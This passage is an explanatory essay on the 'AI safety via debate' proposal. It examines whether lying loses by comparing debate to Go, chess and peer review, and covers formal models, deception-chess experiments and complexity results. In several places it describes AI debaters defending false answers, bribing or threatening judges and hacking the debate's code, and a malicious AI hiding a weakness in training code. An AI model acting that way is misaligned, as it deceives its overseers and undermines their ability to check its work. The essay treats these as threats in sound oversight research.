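# Go, chess and peer review as arguments that lying loses in AI debate

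## The debate game and the two comparisons made for it

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people can't find or check on their own. Two AI systems argue about the question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight. Jan Leike, then co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, defined these methods in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) as techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work.

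AI debate only works if honesty is the better way to win. Two comparisons make that sound likely. One is to Go and chess, where a beginner who watches two masters play can tell who won without understanding their moves. The other is to peer review, where scientists, who all want their own results believed, expose each other's errors. The comparisons have quite different histories and support different claims.

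### How a debate runs

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads everything and names the winner, with an instruction such as "pick whoever told you the most useful true thing".
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look like the right answer. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, she resigns. She can't switch to Hawaii, because her first answer has already lost to Bali. The debate never covers beaches or prices, because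 it follows only the line of argument that the two debaters think most likely to decide the matter.

A few of the rules differ from those of a courtroom or a school debating club. Nobody assigns the sides, so neither debater has to defend something false. Experimenters usually break this rule and order one debater to lie, since they want to see whether the liar loses. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, which is much less work than in a tournament, where debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered.

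The last step makes the game zero-sum. If Alice wins with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*, so each can gain only at the other's expense. The method needs this because Bob must benefit from exposing Alice. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test for honesty. Two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent story in which both were lying.

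### Self-play and equilibrium

The debaters learn by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself and training strengthens whatever won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. Self-play suits debate because it keeps the two sides evenly matched, and a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent could not refute. It also lets a weak debater start against an equally weak one and face better opposition as it improves. Because human verdicts are slow and expensive, a model trained to predict them would do most of the judging.

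The hope is that self-play training settles near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both debaters tell the truth and either would be caught lying, neither has a reason to change, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if most lies would get past the opponent and the judge, a debater gains by starting to lie. Self-play is very good at finding such gains, so the same procedure that produces honest debaters in the first case produces skilled liars in the second.

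The case for debate therefore depends on the refutation claim, which Irving and colleagues present as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they also hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

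Those further hopes can fail even if the refutation claim is true. Two debaters might both become honest, forget how to catch lies through lack of practice, and then lose to the first one that goes back to lying. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), concedes that self-play has worked well in Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee that it reaches optimal play. This matters because users of a trained system need not hold a debate. They can ask a question and stop at the opening answer. No opponent challenges that answer, so its honesty depends on the training.

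"Lie" is a slightly misleading word here because it suggests intent. Irving's later essay with Amanda Askell, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), points out that a system trained on human approval may have no notion of truth apart from what people approve of. The refutation claim only requires that a debater defend a wrong answer.

### The Go comparison

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. When play stops, the player with the higher score wins. In chess, the players take turns moving pieces until one gives checkmate, an attack the king cannot escape. In both games the rules determine the result, so nobody has to judge who won.

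Irving and colleagues draw two arguments from Go. One starts with a board position and the question "What is the best move?" AlphaZero proposes a move, and nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can see which side has more points. On this view, AlphaZero is already a debate system in which the rules of Go determine the winner.

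The other argument concerns the players. An amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can guess that the winner is the better player, even without being able to assess the moves. The amateur learns only who is probably more skilled, whereas the novice in the AlphaZero case was supposed to learn whether a particular move was right. The AlphaZero case is closer to debate, because the judge of a debate wants to know which answer is correct rather than which debater is more talented.

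The paper later objects to a version of debate in which the judge would rate each statement separately. It argues that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but would struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game laid out.

Go also influenced the invention of debate, as Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about systems that explain their answers, and then about systems that explain the explanations, in a series that seemed to have no end. After the success of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, he saw that if one part of the system looked for flaws in an answer and another looked for flaws in the flaws, the result was a zero-sum game, a kind of problem machine learning had just turned out to be very good at. AlphaGo's success is a reason to think that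 debaters will become strong, but it has no bearing on whether strong debaters will be honest.

The interviewer asked whether there was a gap between training agents to say what is good and useful and having them do it. Irving answered by returning to Go, where two players compete within a game, but over many games the community of players learns which moves are best. When asked how debate would produce a system with the right values, he first assumed that the truth is the winning move, but then said that the assumptions in his account were large.

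### Where the science comparison comes from

Peer review does not appear in the argument of the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues choose the law as their example of a human institution that resembles debate, because experts there explain technical details to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. They are cautious about the comparison, and say that debate's designers would benefit from knowing when legal argument reaches the truth and when it doesn't. OpenAI's announcement also used a legal example, with expert witnesses before a jury.

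*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions peer review as something that might improve the judges, either by training them or by having several of them check one another's verdicts. It comes closer to comparing science with debate when it proposes an experiment in which two experts, in physics for example, argue before a layperson and one of them is told to lie. The essay also warns that experts outside law, politics and philosophy may have had little practice at building a coherent false story. This matters for anyone reasoning from science to debate, because any errors scientists catch in each other's work are mostly honest mistakes.

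Games and science first appear together in Leike's 2022 blog post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation, and gives examples from formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. He says a sport is only worth watching if spectators can see who is ahead and who is playing brilliantly. This is a stronger claim than the one about the Go amateur, who cannot reliably tell good moves from bad. He is more guarded about research. He grants that funders have trouble telling good work from bad, but argues that conference referees agree with each other surprisingly often, given that a review takes hours and a paper takes months. He says the principle underlies recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, and "to some extent debate".

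In Leike's peer review example, referees read a finished paper and score it. Nobody argues, and Leike does not claim that dishonest authors get caught.

Few other statements tie scientific criticism to debate. The most direct one comes from an audience member at a talk by Leike (2023), *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The audience member had often listened to physicists talk about quantum gravity without really following them, had found that it helped to get two of them to argue with each other, and supposed that Leike had the same idea in mind. Part of the remark is inaudible in the transcript. Leike replied about chess, which he called really easy because you can just look at who won. He didn't explain how to tell who won an argument about quantum gravity. He has since repeated the general principle, without the physics example, to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and in *Scaling Reinforcement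 Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), where he called it a common theme of scalable oversight.

More recently, *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) applied debate to peer review, using debate between models to find limitations that a scientific paper leaves unstated. A sceptical model makes a criticism, a model acting as the paper's advocate attacks it, and the sceptic must then withdraw the criticism or support it better. Using debate as a reviewing tool in this way gives no reason to think that lying loses in debate.

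The argument from science therefore has no standard version, and it would be unfair to treat Irving, Christiano and Amodei as committed to it. It is still worth examining because scientists argue in words about the world, as AI debaters would and Go players do not.

### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the persuasive force of both comparisons comes from running together three claims:

- Judging a product is easier than making it.
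- Judging a contest is easier than judging a product.
- Refuting a lie is easier than sustaining it.

Leike's principle is that judging a product is easier than making it. As an example, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he is bad at gymnastics but knows a graceful flip when he sees one. The principle holds for many tasks, and Irving and colleagues use it to support a simpler method than debate, in which people compare a system's outputs and say which they prefer. They propose debate for tasks where the principle fails because an answer looks fine but has a flaw that the judge would never notice alone. Conference referees who can assess a paper in a few hours are therefore evidence for the simpler method.

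Leike himself lists cases where checking work is harder than doing it. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. He also warns that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Someone reviewing possibly malicious code that is too dangerous to run might find it quicker to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the hidden flaw. A debater that defends a false answer in order to win is also producing work built to deceive.

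The Go arguments support the claim that judging a contest is easier than judging a product. The novice can't assess AlphaZero's move but can add up the score once two copies of the program have finished the game. Irving and colleagues rely on a related claim, that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, when they plan to train a fairly modest model to predict human verdicts. If they were wrong and the judge model had to reach human level before anyone could train a debater, Irving said, the builders would first have to solve the alignment problem for the judge, and debate would come too late to help. In 2019 he considered the question unresolved.

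Both of these claims are about the judge, whereas the refutation claim is about the debaters and can be false even when the judge is excellent. If false answers are easier to argue for, a judge who always recognises the better-argued case will reliably choose the liar. In an example from the paper, two debaters have seen a coin land, and the judge will never see it. One says heads and the other says tails. Nothing the honest debater could say would prove the liar wrong, even to a cleverer judge.

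Go gives less support than it appears to for the claim that lying loses in debate. Players don't assert anything by placing a stone, though a move can be read as the claim "this move wins". If that claim is false, the opponent by definition has an adequate reply, and the final score shows when that reply has succeeded. Neither the existence of a reply nor a visible sign of its success is guaranteed in a debate in ordinary language. Science would be better evidence if critics could find errors with less effort than authors need to defend them, but Leike's agreement figures don't measure that.

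Irving and colleagues ran one small test of the refutation claim, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six inked pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could leave the choice open, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as the liar's win. With four pixels the difference was larger, 85.2% against 59.7%. If the liar could leave its choice open and the honest debater also had to move first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the four-pixel games.

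For each number of pixels, the pictures and the classifier were the same whether or not the liar had to commit itself, so how hard it was to lie depended heavily on the rules. The rules probably also explain why most of the successful lies were false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not give the best answer to "this is an 8", which is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The liars could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one, a restriction that no liar has in conversation.

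OpenAI's staff also played an informal version in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The players could say anything they liked, and each could reveal one true pixel. The honest player usually won. But OpenAI reports that they usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because detailed lies are hard to invent. The essay with Askell gives the example of a judge who could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. Human liars struggle under that time pressure, but a language model that produces fluent detail at any speed may not.

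*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise and are also better critics. The refutation claim holds only if the critic keeps its advantage as both abilities improve.

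## Why a beginner can tell who won a game of Go

A beginner can tell who won a game of Go without judging how well either player played. They only have to check that each move was legal, count the final board and compare the two totals.

A few rules determine whether a move is legal. A player puts one stone on an empty point, then removes any enemy group that no longer touches an empty point. A rule called ko stops a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would restore the position from before the opponent's move.

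Counting differs a little between rule sets. Under area scoring, the method used in China, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. Here is the end of a game on a five-by-five board, far smaller than the usual nineteen-by-nineteen. Black's stones are solid, White's are hollow, and the dots are empty points.

```
○ · ● ○ ·
· · ● ○ ·
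● ● ● ○ ○
· · ● ○ ·
· · ● ○ ·
```

Black can surround and capture the white stone in the top left corner whatever White does, so the players agree to take it off. Black then has 7 stones and 8 surrounded points, which makes 15. White has 6 stones and 4 surrounded points, which makes 10. Black wins by 5, not counting the points that White normally receives for moving second.

A beginner could go wrong only in judging the stone in the corner. If the beginner counts it as living, the three empty points beside it touch both colours and belong to nobody, and the result is 11 to 11. Irving and colleagues say that even a novice can judge the game, but they don't discuss scoring. Under the rules, players who disagree about a stone keep playing, so the beginner needs no expertise to settle the question. Black surrounds the stone in two moves and removes it, and the count is 15 to 10 again. The extra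 moves don't lower Black's score, because a stone on one of Black's own points is worth as much as the empty point was.

In chess, the last step is to see whether a king is in checkmate. Suppose a white rook on e8 attacks a black king on g8, Black has pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no black piece can capture the rook or step in between. The pawns occupy three of the king's five neighbouring squares, and the rook covers the other two. This is checkmate, and a beginner can confirm it one square at a time. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) represent the result as 1 if White has given checkmate, 0 if Black has, and 0.5 for a draw.

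Chess masters rarely play on until checkmate. The loser usually resigns earlier, and a beginner looking at the board at that moment might have no idea why. But the loser resigns because the opponent could force checkmate, so the checkmate rule still decides the result. A losing debater has much less reason to give up, because the debate ends with a judge's opinion, which might favour her.

### A judge who sees a few moves at a time

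Irving and colleagues use the ease of scoring Go to answer a worry about length. A debate might run to 100 statements, and the judge might be able to keep only three of them in mind at once. In Go, they point out, an amateur with that limitation could still name the winner by checking locally that the players followed the rules and then looking at the final score. Even ko involves only the last few positions. (Some rule sets forbid any repetition at all, which takes a longer memory, though the opponent could always point to the earlier position.)

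A beginner can tell who won a game of Go because the board holds nearly everything from the past that still matters. After move 80, nobody needs to know the order in which the stones were played. A debate has no equivalent of the board, so if Alice's 80th statement contradicts her 4th, a judge who sees only statements 78 to 80 won't notice. Bob can point out the contradiction, but then the judge has to decide whether the two statements conflict, which depends on what they mean. Showing the judge only the last few statements doesn't weaken debate in the theoretical model that Irving and colleagues use, but the judge in that model is an algorithm. They accept that people may find this way of judging unnatural and make more mistakes.

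The closest equivalent in words to a game of Go is a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference about objects called functors, which the judge has never heard of. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that its uniqueness follows from what she has accepted, so Alice loses. She can't move her objection to another page, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

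Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. Their own example shows how that might happen. Its four statements leave out that left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, meaning that any two of them have the same structure but may not be the same object. The omission does no harm here, but in another argument it could be the flaw, and the judge in the example wouldn't notice that anything was missing. In Go, by contrast, anyone who knows the rules can spot an illegal move.

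### From a final score to a final statement

The verdict in Go is reliable because the scoring rule covers every ending, is easy to apply and doesn't depend on anything the players say. Each of these conditions is hard to meet when a debate ends with a statement that a person has to weigh.

A Go player can count the score of any finished game, however badly it was played, but nothing ensures that the last statement of a debate settles the question. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points during the debate. The debate isn't working if each new statement near the end still swings the judge to the other side.

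A debate with a fixed length is also more like a game stopped before the end. Suppose two players have 100 moves to show who wins a certain position, and Alice claims that this is too few. Irving and colleagues would have her prove it by playing against Bob, who tries to win within the 100 moves while she tries to hold out. If Bob wins, her claim was false. They want debaters to be able to use the same method to argue that a question is too hard to answer. When a person is judging, though, somebody has to decide how much ignorance is justified, and debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

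Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) argue in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that self-play could take AlphaZero past human level precisely because a computer can easily verify who has won a game of Go. Counting the board takes no longer when the players are stronger. They contrast this with training a language model to draft laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An expert would have to read the whole document to grade a single attempt. A model that predicts human verdicts would save the expert's time, but it would still give an estimate of a judge's opinion, errors included, rather than a score like the one in Go.

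The last difference is that a debater can influence the judge, whereas a Go player who has lost by 5 points can't change the count by arguing. Human judges tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, a habit that psychologists have measured and call belief bias. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, add bribery and threats to the ways of swaying a judge. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

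Kovařík and Carey also propose measuring how far one can distort a game's payoffs before the winner changes. On the small board above, a scorer who wrongly gives White one of Black's points gets 14 to 11. A second such mistake makes it 13 to 12, and only a third changes the winner. Nobody can work out a margin like this for a judge's opinion. The judge can report their confidence, but a biased judge may be confident and wrong.

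Even in Go, the protection covers only what happens on the board. A capable enough program might attack the software that keeps score. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the debate's code so that both sides win forever. The only defence they offer is that the other debater could win by pointing out the attempt.

Some debates in ordinary language do end with something the judge can see. In OpenAI's game with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, Alice might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until he and Alice disagree about the colour of one pixel. Alice reveals the pixel and wins. She may not need to reveal it, because if she names its colour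 and Bob doesn't use his own single reveal to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The pixel plays the same role as the final score in Go, but only because the debaters can't fake it and the question was about a picture.

### Winning and being right

Even with a perfect judge, the deepest difference between the two cases would remain. In Go and chess, a move is good only because of its effect on the result when both sides continue as well as possible. As Miller and colleagues explain, one can in principle work backwards from the final positions in chess and give every earlier position a value of 1, 0.5 or 0. Programmers have done this for every ending with at most six pieces on the board. If a move in their database forces a win, it makes no sense to object that it isn't really a good move.

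An answer to a question about the world is true or false whoever wins the argument about it. Kovařík and Carey build this separation into their definition of a debate. Their model has a world *w*, a question *q* and a set of possible answers. A function τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) measures how far an answer *a* deviates from the truth. For many questions τ can simply be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Both debaters see the world, and they answer and argue as in the original game. The ending is different:

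1. The judge carries out one experiment, a cheap and perhaps unreliable way of learning something about the world.
2. The rules divide the reward between the debaters, and the answer of the one with more reward becomes the outcome.
3. The deviation of that answer from the truth is the debate's error.

The debaters' rewards depend on the arguments and the experiment, not on τ, which nobody in the debate can consult. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if, in every possible world, every equilibrium leads to an answer with zero error. If the error can never exceed some number ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting. A looser version requires only that the error be at most ε on average.

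They treat each move in a Go match as an argument for the claim "my strategy is the better one". It is easy to tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. In their other example, a choice of restaurant, τ could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the meal, and the experiment could be a comparison of the menus. Suppose dissatisfaction would be 1 at the first restaurant and 6 at the second, but the second has the more attractive menu. A debater who steers the argument towards the menus can win with the second restaurant. The judge has then followed the rules and the debate has a clear winner, but its error is 6.

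The Go example works this neatly only if the question is about the match. A player could open with the best possible move, blunder a hundred moves later and lose. The score would still show who won, but it would mislead a beginner who used it to judge the opening. The definition avoids this problem by considering only debaters who play optimally, but real debaters won't.

Kovařík and Carey study a simplified version of debate, called feature debate, to see how much good judging can achieve. The world is a list of numbers, or features. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater gets *N* turns. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates on each revealed feature without error. With no lies about the facts and an unbiased judge, this setting is about as favourable to debate as possible.

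If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. One more feature can ruin it. The error can then reach 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and ½ on average. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways for this to happen:

- **The true answer is harder to show.** Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater must reveal all ten, whereas the other only has to talk about something else.
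- **The judge never settles.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge stays at 50% until the very last feature comes out. If neither debater can reveal them all, the best strategy for both is to answer "one half", which is always wrong.
- **One side stalls.** A debater reveals an unlikely problem, and the opponent has to spend a turn revealing the equally unlikely fact that solves it. Some problems take several turns to explain away, and the debater can keep raising new ones until the judge's patience runs out.

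The second case has a variant in which nearly all features are 0. After each statement, the judge is confident that no more 1s are coming. Then another 1 appears, and the judge becomes equally confident of the opposite answer. Whoever speaks last therefore wins, whereas the last stone in a well-played game of Go is usually worth about a point. Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

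### Advice in the middle of a game

If the scoring rule makes it easy to tell who won at Go, judging should become much harder when the judge can't see how the game ends. Irving and colleagues concede that an amateur can name the winner but not the mistakes, which suggests the same. Leike is more hopeful. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he says that spectators can tell who is ahead in StarCraft, a war game, from the players' units and economy, and in chess from material and position. Spectators can count units and material, but a strong player can mislead a weak one about position, which Leike says can be difficult to judge well.

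Miller and colleagues designed an experiment around this difficulty. A chess player receives advice from a program that is far stronger than either the player or the opponent. The program may be designed to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice, then may keep it or switch to one the program suggested, so the experimenters can see whether the advice had any effect. They would then look for the probability of a friendly adviser below which the player does best to ignore the advice altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. The paper is a proposal and reports no games.

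The player's task would be hard. A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, since the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. Whether a move looks good depends on human psychology as much as on chess. The friendly adviser has a problem too, because the best move sometimes looks absurd to a human. A hostile adviser can also say anything a friendly one can say in its own defence. Miller and colleagues suggest letting the two kinds of adviser argue in front of the player, and note the resemblance to AI safety via debate.

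Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, tried something similar with human advisers and described it in *Deception Chess: Game #1* (2023). The player, Alex, was a weak amateur with a US Chess Federation rating of very roughly 800 to 900. His three advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. One of them, Zane, was honest, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. The four people discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half hours.

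Alex won. He then put 70% on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

For the first half of the game, the liars mostly suggested good moves to gain Alex's trust. At move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. One of the liars, aphyer, privately thought it was the best move but argued against it, inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex listened to aphyer. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so aphyer's argument had kept Alex from making a mistake. At move 30 Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but the others found it too suspicious to play.

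Alex said he had concentrated on judging moves and hadn't tried to test the advisers. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to come up with good ones, which supports Leike's principle, but he learned little about who was lying by comparing them. The result was also partly due to the opponent, which gave away pawns and collapsed before aphyer had tried any serious sabotage.

In the second game, by contrast, the player lost. Max was new to chess, while his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website Chess.com. Short of time, he followed one liar's advice and captured a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder. White took his queen on the next move and eventually gave checkmate. Yet Max was already sure that the adviser he had followed was lying, and once Zane told him that there were two liars, he identified the other with 90% confidence.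 Because Max was a beginner, the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they relied on general principles, which the liars could invoke just as easily as the honest adviser.

Zane organised only two games, too few to establish how often advice like this succeeds. But they show that winning a game is different from working out who is lying, and the Go comparison conflates the two. Alex won despite trusting the wrong person, and Max lost despite identifying both liars. In each game the board showed who had won, but the players could only guess who had told the truth until the advisers revealed themselves.

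In a November 2023 exercise listed on LessWrong's *Chess* page, readers judged arguments about chess moves without seeing the game played out. Richard Willis wrote honest and deceptive arguments about a position and asked readers which move they would play. A reader rated 2100, far above the intended audience, studied the position and the arguments and still chose the weaker move. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength to make a good test. In a second position, readers could question the advisers. One questioned them at length and ended up 75% confident in the liar. According to a chess engine, the liar's move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of the same size. Only a handful of people took part, and Willis played all the advisers himself.

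### Scoring rules outside board games

The rules of a game settle some questions about it, such as what payoff a player can expect, but not others, such as how much fun it is. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models both kinds of question about more than 100 new board games and compared the answers with over 450 human judgements. The models' performance was more uneven on fun. On both kinds of question, models that reasoned before answering generally agreed with people more than models that didn't, but the agreement weakened as models came closer to game-theoretically optimal answers. So human judgement is an imperfect guide even to questions that the rules can settle.

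Programmers have something close to a scoring rule in unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike a Go score, which can settle the game for either player, a unit test can only settle a debate against the program. Suppose Alice claims that a program sorts lists correctly and Bob disagrees. If Bob can name a list that it gets wrong, running the program easily proves his point, however eloquent Alice is. Alice has no equally decisive move, because even a thousand passed tests don't show that the program will handle the next list.

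Tests are also weakest against deliberate deception. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes training code and secretly controls a source of randomness. This is enough to plant a hidden weakness in the model being trained, and the code could still pass all ordinary tests. Tests also can't help if the code is too dangerous to run.

A machine-checked proof comes closer to the Go count. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts or rejects the proof. Like the score in Go, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive or capable the prover is. Machine checking also removes the difficulty with the judge who knew nothing about functors, because Lean would reject a proof that left out a necessary qualification. But a rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, since a better proof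 may exist. And somebody still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

The rule also applies only to proofs written in such a language. If an AI system writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, the mathematicians who read it must, like a debate judge, assess an argument by a system that may be better at the subject than they are.

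Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why the mathematical techniques behind such checks don't extend directly to human judgement. Computer scientists have proved that a weak verifier can reliably check the work of a far more powerful prover, but only for tasks with precise definitions. Several of the main theorems become false when a step of the task is to ask a person what they think. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly solve this problem by making two provers compete. Under their assumptions, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements stays fixed no matter how long the argument gets.

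One assumption is that the debaters can write out their reasoning so that people could judge whether it was correct, given enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their main theorem for judges with variable opinions in Lean, so a machine has checked the proof. This check can't establish whether real arguments and judges satisfy the assumption.

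## How one line of play can stand for all the others

A game's score shows only who won that game. Whether the opening position was good for Black depends on every other game that could have followed from it, and nobody could play them all. One game can still be good evidence about the rest if both players chose their moves well.

An invented game of three moves shows why. Alice moves, Bob replies, and Alice moves again. The numbers are Alice's winning margin, so she wants a high number and Bob wants a low one.

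| Alice opens | Bob replies | Endings open to Alice | Alice's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| Left | b | 2 or −4 | 2 |
| Right | c | 9 or 6 | 9 |
| Right | d | −1 or −3 | −1 |

We can solve the game by working backwards. Alice has the last move, so she will take the best ending in whichever row she reaches. If she opens Left, Bob compares 5 with 2 and replies b. If she opens Right, he compares 9 with −1 and replies d, so she loses by 1. With best play on both sides, Alice therefore opens Left, Bob replies b, and Alice wins by 2.

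A spectator at that game sees one of eight possible endings. The other seven still matter because they are the reasons for the players' choices. Bob avoided a because Alice would then have won by 5, and Alice avoided Right because of d. The spectator doesn't need to know this, as long as they trust that Bob would have played a reply that beat Left if he had one.

Now suppose the question is whether Right is a winning move. It isn't, because Bob can refute it with d. But if Bob overlooks d and replies c, Alice wins by 9. The spectator sees a bigger win than Left could have produced and can't tell from the moves or the score that Bob made a mistake. A mistake by Alice misleads the spectator in the other direction. If she opens with Left, which is a winning move, and then chooses −4, Left looks like a losing move.

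So one game records what two players found, but it is far from a proof. To prove that Left wins, Alice would have to show her answer to both of Bob's possible replies. In a game of 100 turns with two options at each, Bob has 50 turns, so a proof would have to cover about a quadrillion endings, while a single game reaches only one.

### From moves to arguments

Irving and colleagues replace the moves of a game with statements in a debate. They argue that the full reason an answer is right is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large to show to anyone. But a single path through the tree is evidence about the rest if two strong opponents chose it.

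In its simplest form, the holiday debate has only two turns. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge says which is better. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, Alice's only safe choice is the best one, because Bob can beat any other. The judge therefore learns something about every destination after hearing about only two.

In the later turns, the debaters can point out flaws that the judge doesn't know about, such as the late passport. This can change the judge's mind more than once, so the debate doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure.

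The judge can also learn from what the debaters leave out. If neither mentions beaches, then beaches probably wouldn't have changed the result. But this inference depends on the debaters' skill, as in the small game. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, the debate stops at Alice's objection. The transcript is then the same as if no expedited service existed, so somebody who should have gone to Bali goes to Alaska.

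Following one path works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them changes little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs to be tested in experiments.

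### How far perfect play could take a judge

Irving and colleagues made the argument exact by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

A fast judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser supplies a solution that the judge only has to check, the judge can also answer the questions in NP. Filling in a very large sudoku may be hard, for example, but checking a completed one is easy. Adding an opponent lets the judge handle questions about whether some proposal survives every objection, and each further turn adds another layer:

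∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, the *x*s are the debaters' statements, and *H* is the judge. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Alice wins with perfect play if there is a first statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement she can make, and so on until the judge decides in her favour.

If the number of turns may also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves is one of them. The proof that debate can settle them all is only a few lines long, because a textbook theorem shows how to write any PSPACE problem as a chain like the one above.

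Suppose a judge can tell whether a single number is prime but can't count the primes in a long range. Alice announces a total for the range and splits it into totals for the two halves. Bob says which half she got wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge can check.

There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. The debate could go like this:

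| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

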